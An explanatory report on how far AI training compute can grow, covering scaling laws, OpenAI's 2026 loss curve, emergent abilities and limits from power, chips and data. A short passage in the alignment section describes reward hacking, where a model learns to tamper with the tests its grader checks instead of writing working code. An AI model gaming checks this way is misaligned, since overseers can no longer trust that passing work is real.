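# AI with far greater computing power or human-like reasoning: prospects, alignment and governance

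## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what otherwise takes human thought. Expectations about its future rest largely on two prospects. AI systems may get much more computing power, perhaps a thousand or a million times what they have today, and they may come to reason as people do. Either change could make AI far more useful, and either would affect whether people can get AI systems to do what they want and stop them when they do not.

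Computing power is an input, while human-like reasoning is a property of how a machine works. A machine can have plenty of computing power and think nothing like a person. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of possible moves. The computer scientist Richard Sutton recalled in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that many chess researchers were unhappy with this result, objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played chess. A machine could also, in principle, copy human reasoning faithfully but run on hardware so weak that it took a week over a sentence.

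A single AI could still have both far greater computing power and human-like reasoning. Enough computing power, spent on a general method of learning, might produce human-like reasoning that nobody designed. At least on the surface, something like this has already happened. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how GPT-4 turned out to be good at working through problems in written steps, and how OpenAI then worked to draw out that ability deliberately. It is much harder to tell whether such steps resemble human thinking. Alternatively, someone might design an AI modelled on the human mind and run it with far more computing power than the brain has.

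### How much is a lot of compute?

People in the field shorten computing power to "compute". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, use the word broadly, for all the processing power and hardware that AI needs. For comparing models a narrower sense is more useful: the amount of calculation that goes into training or running one. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers size up a training run by its total number of FLOP. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of steps per second.)

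If all eight billion people alive each did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, they would need about 400 million years to complete 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) and about 40 million years to complete 10^25. That tenfold difference is one order of magnitude. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, and a millionfold increase is six.

Current models are roughly in this range. Anthropic, a leading AI company, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with far less. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Outsiders had generally guessed too high. McCandlish added that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, the procedures by which models learn, and not only from more arithmetic. Two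 models trained with the same FLOP total can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

### One model, from raw text to answers

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, is old by now but a convenient example. In Pachocki's simplified account, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge amount of data, and then applies various techniques to bring out what the model can do.

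Pretraining works by prediction. A neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, receives text chopped into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program looks up what probability the real next token got, and nudges the numbers so that it would have got a little more. Then it moves on, over and over. The average error is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

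L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token in position i. A lower score is better. The model behind o1 scored about 0.904 on a test set of OpenAI's own code. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, this is a perplexity of e^0.904, or about 2.5, which means that the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens.

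Predicting text can require understanding it. It is hard to guess the next line of a proof without following the proof, or the next line of a debugging session without some idea of where the bug is. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from getting better at predicting text, and that the developer's later work mainly puts that intelligence to use.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader rewards the good attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind them more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had practically the same loss as o1. Yet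 GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, according to Kaplan's figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Index points mean little by themselves. The evaluation group METR uses a more tangible measure, the length of programming task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1. The figure for o1 is ten times higher, although the two models' pretraining loss differed by less than one per cent.

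Part of the gain came from how o1 produces answers. Each answer takes computation beyond what was used in training, known as inference compute, and o1 uses more of it than earlier models did because it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. So a developer that suddenly had much more compute could use it for a bigger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning, longer thinking, or running more copies of the model at once, and there is no reason to expect the same result from each.

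### Alignment, AGI and superintelligence

An AI system is aligned if its aims and conduct fit what people intend and value. Reinforcement learning can fail to produce such a system. Suppose the grader rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, and it earns the same reward either way. Kaplan also warns that flawed reward schemes can lead directly to agents that pursue the score.

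Control, as distinct from alignment, is people's ability to oversee a system, correct it and shut it down, whatever its aims are. OpenAI argued in a November 2026 statement that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of cognitive work, but more precise definitions differ. Sarma and colleagues list eight, ranging from AI that can do most economically valuable work to AI whose effects on society rival those of the Industrial Revolution. Another scores systems on ten domains that psychologists use to describe human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness.

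Forecasts depend heavily on the definition used. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. For the full automation of labour, their median was 2116. AI has since moved too fast for either date to be a good guide, but a 69-year gap between two descriptions that sound nearly alike is still a reason to check which one a forecast uses. Some of the gap may reflect the difference between a capability existing and people using it. Sarma and colleagues separate the point when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from its wide deployment and from measurable effects on the economy or on security. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity in American manufacturing. AI could be much quicker, since software spreads over existing networks.

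The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from original scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. A machine that outdid every living mathematician but lacked social skills would not qualify.

### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading group notes on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

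Speed alone would be a large change. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) includes a passage in which Bostrom says a mind sped up a millionfold could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. He thought digital hardware left plenty of room for this speedup because its components are some ten million times faster than neurons.

More compute most directly increases the number of copies of an existing model that can run at once. Twice the hardware can run about twice as many copies, with no new ideas needed. Extra hardware increases speed less reliably, because some steps in reasoning have to wait for earlier ones. Compute improves quality least directly, because the improvement has to come through training, and developers find out by trying how much a given amount of compute yields.

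Numbers are in some ways the weakest of the three, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to reach superintelligence by buying more computers. The work has to divide into parts that can run side by side, the parts have to communicate, and no single part gets done any sooner. The reading-group notes give the example of looking up a fact online. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately do only a bit better than one.

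Science may be an example. One participant in the group's discussion claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He or she blamed organisation, because a field has limited attention and so most new work goes unread. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments on the material were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable result required an extremely difficult one. Neither participant had data that could settle the question. The answer matters for AI because digital copies that share memories might avoid much of the organisational problem, but better coordination would not restore the supply of easy discoveries.

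Bostrom also argued that each form could lead to the others. A fast enough mind, or enough ordinary minds, could work on designing a better one. The statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion starts from this idea.

### The bitter lesson, and the ambition it disappointed

Many researchers expect so much from compute because of a pattern that Sutton described in 2019. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps in the short term and is satisfying. In the long run progress levels off, and a breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, general methods that use far more computation. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. The pattern arises because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed.

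Go followed the same course as chess about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn replaced hand-made notions of edges and shapes.

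Sutton argues from historical cases that he picked, and it is easy to read too much into the argument. His claim is about methods that keep improving as compute grows, and people still have to invent those methods, so he was not saying that hardware is enough by itself. McCandlish's remark about algorithms is compatible with this claim as long as the algorithms are general. Language models fit it less well, because although nobody writes the rules of grammar into them, as Sutton's lesson recommends, they learn from text that people wrote and so are full of human knowledge. Sutton wanted agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

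In each of these cases, the losing approach followed an older ambition to make machines that work the way people think. Sutton is not neutral about that ambition, but his objection is serious. Minds are far more complicated than anyone's picture of them, so a program based on "how we think we think" copies the picture rather than the mind. The objection has less force against copying the brain itself. Bostrom's 1998 paper considered creating software by bottom-up methods like those of biological brains, asked how hard it would be for neuroscience to learn enough to make this work, and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. If the brain's way of learning is itself a general method that improves with more compute, copying it would not go against Sutton's advice.

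### Where AI stands in December 2026

Some of what follows from these ideas has already happened. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics once pretraining loss reached about 0.76, and Pachocki reports similarly important new abilities in cybersecurity. By METR's measure, GPT-3.5 could manage programming tasks of about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours by February 2026, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and were getting harder to measure. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026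 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in compute, but AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* likewise describes AI systems as increasingly building their own successors. Anthropic also has three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

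## How more training compute becomes more capability

Developers can forecast fairly accurately how much a larger pretraining run will lower a model's loss, but they are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do. They forecast loss using equations that researchers have been testing since 2020, whereas they infer the link between loss and ability mostly from existing models.

### Scaling laws

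A scaling law is an equation that links a model's loss to the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. To find one, researchers train many small models, plot their losses and fit a curve, which they can then extend to larger models. The usual form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the pretraining loss. N is now the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are fitted constants.

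The term A/Nᵃ is the loss from the network's limited size. A small network has no room for rare facts or subtle patterns, so this term shrinks as the network grows. B/Dᵇ is the loss from limited data, and it shrinks as the model trains on more text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network trained on infinite text. Nobody can be certain how a sentence that begins "My neighbour's name is" will continue, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. The loss above E is the reducible loss.

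As a rule of thumb, training a network takes C ≈ 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the number of parameters can therefore train on only half as much text.

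Researchers took a few years to work out how best to divide compute between model size and training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. The paper recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

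Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

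*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's plots and found that DeepMind's constants fitted it badly. DeepMind's margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, which agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

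### A hundred times the compute

Suppose a developer has 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 20 tokens per parameter. Then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N is 100 billion and D is 2 trillion. With a hundred times the compute, N and D each grow tenfold. Besiroglu's constants then give these losses:

| | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 20 trillion |
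| Loss from limited size | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.066 | 0.028 |
| Reducible loss | 0.138 | 0.061 |
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total loss | 1.955 | 1.878 |

The same result follows from the exponents. If N and D both grow as the square root of C, the size term falls as C^(−a/2) and the data term as C^(−b/2). Both exponents are close to −0.18, so a hundredfold increase in compute leaves about 44% of the reducible loss (100^(−0.18) ≈ 0.44), and a thousandfold increase leaves about 29%.

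However, the total loss falls by only 4%. This drop of 0.077 is smaller than the gap between Hoffmann's estimate of the floor (1.69) and Besiroglu's, although both estimates came from the same training runs. So researchers know the slope of the curve much better than its floor.

Small changes in total loss have gone along with large changes in what models can do, so a hundredfold increase in training compute can matter even if it lowers loss by only 4%. According to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 used about a hundred times as much compute as its predecessor. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples.

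### Better recipes and smaller models

The constants in a scaling law are specific to one training recipe and one body of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much recipes and data had each improved. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because they could not compare losses across different training data. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvements in data were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvements in models to a 3.7-fold increase.

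Those runs were about ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the balance may well differ at the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting text matters less for large networks, which have room for a lot of mediocre text. They also think better model designs kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit their test could not measure.

A big training budget does not make up for poor training methods. Transformer reported that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements its competitors had paid to develop.

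Developers also deliberately depart from the Chinchilla ratio. It gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, about 2N FLOP per token. Patel and Han say frontier models are up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum. If that refers to tokens per parameter, the developer in the example would train 10 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens instead of 100 billion on 2 trillion. By Besiroglu's constants, the loss would be 2.006 rather than 1.955, about what the Chinchilla ratio would give with a sixth of the training compute. However, the model would need only a tenth as much compute to generate each token. This is worthwhile for a company that has many users or whose models generate long reasoning before they answer.

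### OpenAI's loss curve

Until November 2026, outsiders had little chance to compare loss with ability across several generations of a leading company's models. OpenAI then published loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, along with Pachocki's account of what the models could do at each level of loss. The middle column below converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

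| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive reasoning in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

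These losses were measured on OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than ordinary web text, so they are not comparable with the figures near 1.9 above. The differences look tiny partly because much of any program is easy to predict, such as where a bracket closes, which most models get right. Further improvement has to come from the harder tokens, where the right continuation depends on what the program is for.

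Pachocki predicts the next abilities by extrapolating from the recent past, and he admits that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The link between loss and abilities is suggestive, but it comes from one company's sequence of models, and nearly everything else about those models was improving too. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning and longer thinking, which is why GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 against 149), according to Kaplan's figures in IT之家. The mathematical results may have needed a loss of 0.76, or the loss may have happened to be 0.76 when several other improvements made the results possible.

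OpenAI does not know the floor for this dataset either, so the distance to 0.69 is hard to judge. As an illustration, if loss on OpenAI's code falls with compute at the same rate as in Besiroglu's fit and the floor is 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 took the equivalent of about five times the compute, and reaching 0.69 would take another factor of 2.5. If the floor is 0.6, the same two steps take factors of about 40 and 25. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to slow near the floor. He also expects each small gain there to bring a larger leap in intelligence, though nobody has measured this effect.

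The published chart plots loss against dates, so it cannot show how much OpenAI gained from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka wanted to see the same plot against training FLOP. With that plot, outsiders could begin to separate the two.

### Why did the loss fall so fast in 2026?

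Cotra and Denain calculated their sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, so the steeper line is based on a few points from less than one year.

In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) objected that the kink has a fairly ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, two years of accumulated research took effect at once, and the company had a lot of room to make its runs bigger. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model known as Spud, from about that time, in similar terms. gw did not claim to be certain of this explanation, but thought METR should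 have treated it as the default hypothesis.

There is decent evidence for the backlog. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that for 18 months its gains came only from later stages of training. If so, the flat part of the curve partly reflects repeated releases of the same pretrained model under new names. By METR's slopes, the loss fell by an average of a little under 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. Pachocki attributes most of the speed-up to long-term research and investment, which also fits this explanation. If the explanation is correct, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. A sustained fall at the 2026 rate would need another cause, and AI's growing role in designing new models is the obvious candidate.

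The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. It also consists of code, so a developer could lower this loss by adding more code to the training mix, without making the model better at much else. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would exaggerate the difference between the two slopes, but a change in 2024 could hardly cause a drop in 2026.

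Broader measures of ability show no comparable break. On 5 December METR offered a possible reason, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and benchmark scores include that gain while pretraining loss does not. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that had gone through less review than its usual reports. The history of OpenAI's models supports it, since reinforcement learning kept raising benchmark scores while the loss was flat. A steady capability index and a loss curve with a sharp bend can therefore both be accurate. In any case, a sevenfold change in how fast the loss falls does not imply a sevenfold change in how fast capability improves.

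### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

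In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most sudden jumps in ability come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, so as p rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.2% to 8% to 59%. When the researchers instead counted the wrong digits, the same kind of models improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that gave no credit for a near miss. The researchers also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

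This is convincing for arithmetic, but many important tasks are also all-or-nothing, such as a mathematical proof, which a single false step makes invalid. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake is fatal, a model that errs on 8% of steps will finish it about once in 4,000 attempts. Halving the error rate three times raises the success rate to 1.7%, then 13%, then 37%. The error rate falls steadily, but someone who tries each model a few times will see only failures until a model suddenly succeeds. OpenAI's experience with open mathematical problems could be an example, since a problem counts as either solved or unsolved.

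Evidence also suggests that some jumps do not come from the scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tracked models of several sizes through pretraining. On certain tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss also performed about equally well. This supports Pachocki's choice to watch loss, at least for models that have only been pretrained.

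The dispute matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because a smooth measure helps forecasters only if they choose it before the larger model exists, and the right measure is much easier to find afterwards.

### Predicting a model 100 or 1,000 times larger

Forecasts over such distances have worked before. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Kaplan regards loss as a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining.

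OpenAI could make the programming forecast because the small models already solved some of the problems some of the time, so it had a success rate to extrapolate. Other abilities were harder to predict. One test asked whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on this test as they got larger, and extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

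A developer planning a run with 100 times more compute can expect the reducible loss to fall by somewhat more than half, if it has ten times as much suitable text and the recipe still works at that size. With 1,000 times more compute, it would need about 32 times as much text. If current models complete a task once in a thousand tries, the developer can measure that rate and make a reasonable guess at the rate after the larger run, but it has no rate to extrapolate from for tasks that no current model has ever completed. Pachocki has no such rate for the abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI may not yet have tests for them.

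There is also little experience with training at this scale. In 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. A hundredfold increase over a run of 10^26 FLOP would be 10^28 FLOP, ten times larger than the run he described.

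## How far computing power and its efficient use can grow

A developer that wants to increase its training compute a hundredfold, from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, can use more chips, use better chips or run them for longer. It can also improve its methods, so that it needs less compute to get the same result. Outsiders can follow the hardware fairly well, because chip makers report their sales and large data centres show up in satellite images. They know much less about training runs and methods, which most leading companies keep secret.

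### Growth rates at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, supplies most of the rates below. Epoch AI also tracks the record computing capacity at a single site, and its *AI data centers* gives the matching record for electrical power.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
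| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 6.6 months | As of 2026 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | 10 months | Since mid-2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Since 2023 |

The rates are at least consistent. If spending on a training run grows 3.5-fold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation, the run's total computation grows about 5.2-fold.

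The training compute figure is based on models that were among the five largest of their time. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year, but many of the data points are estimates made by people outside the companies. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It was still the largest known in mid-2026, when fivefold yearly growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either some company has done a larger run without disclosing it, or the largest runs have fallen behind the trend.

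Analysts compare data centres in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of Nvidia's H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. In August 2024 the largest site, one of Google's, had the capacity of 80,000 H100s. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now has about 1.5 million. If all of Colossus 2 were used to train one model, with its chips averaging 30% of their peak speed, it would perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days and 10^28 FLOP in about eight and a half months. Owners are unlikely to devote a whole site to one model for that long, so these figures are better treated as upper limits than as forecasts.

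The record may also grow more slowly from here. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If that is the next record, the doubling time lengthens from seven months to about eleven. Epoch AI's tracker covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so it could be missing a site, though one this large would be hard to overlook.

Chip sales are the broadest measure because they cover every company and use. They grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than the capacity of Colossus 2.

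For the cost of a run, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour per chip, 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining, 15 to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, give costs from $120 million to $560 million.

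Before the final training run of a model, a developer also pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and roughly 10% of that went to the final runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that the share was 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before going public. The full compute bill behind a model can therefore be four to ten times the published cost of "training" it.

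### What could stop the growth

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four physical constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
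| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with power running short first and chips second. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates the trend to about 10^29 FLOP, which it describes as a thousand times the compute of the largest models at the time. That is only 200 times the estimate for Grok 4, however.

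The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each H100 drew up to 1,700 watts, for a total of up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. *AI in 2030* puts the figure at about 10 gigawatts.

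The United States has some 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the main difficulty is getting enough power to the right places in time. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, while the most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five. Developers can partly avoid this problem by splitting a training run across several sites, or by building solar farms with batteries or gas plants that bypass the grid. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI judges that power is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and thinks the problem can be solved after that. Epoch AI also finds it plausible that AI data centres worldwide will have more than 100 gigawatts of power capacity by 2030, over half of it in the United States.

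Chip supply depends mainly on advanced packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory. The 2024 analysis projected that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for one training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. A developer runs short of chips sooner than those figures suggest because it also needs them for its customers and experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. He thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to commit about half the company's chips to such a run for three months.

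Training runs also cannot outgrow chip sales forever, because they compete with other uses for the same chips. *AI in 2030* estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute, and projected that installed compute would grow 2.3-fold a year. If runs grow fivefold a year and last no longer than before, their share will rise tenfold in about three years, to a quarter of the total. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute still goes to something other than frontier AI, so the leading developers can take a bigger share. Once they can take no more, runs will have to grow more slowly unless the total grows faster.

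Data is harder to judge. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^29 FLOP would use about 580 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human-written text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and developers who train small models for longer would need more than the rule implies. Images, video and audio might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, although nobody knows how much a model learns from a token of video compared with a token of text. Models can also generate their own training data, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. By one estimate, DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems, from which it generated trillions of tokens of training data. A lack of data therefore looks unlikely to stop growth completely, but the wide range in the table reflects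 how uncertain the limit is.

Communication delays also limit the size of training runs, but this limit is well above the others. In each training step, signals pass forward through every layer and then back, and the next step cannot start until the parameters have been updated. Developers save time by processing more text in each step. Beyond the critical batch size, however, adding more text to a step improves the model less and less, so larger runs need more steps, one after another. Epoch AI expected this limit to be at least 3 × 10^30 FLOP with current hardware.

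The length of training runs will probably stop growing much sooner. Since 2020, frontier developers have made their runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months is not worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake it. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If everything else stays the same, growth in training compute will then slow from 5 times to about 3.6 times a year.

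Growth in computing power also depends on investment. Epoch AI expects the cluster behind a 2030 frontier model to cost about $200 billion. It argues that companies could justify this if their revenue kept tripling each year. It also argues that AI that doubled output on half of all remote work tasks could raise GDP by 7 to 10%. Epoch AI calls investment the largest uncertainty, because companies must commit the money years before they see returns.

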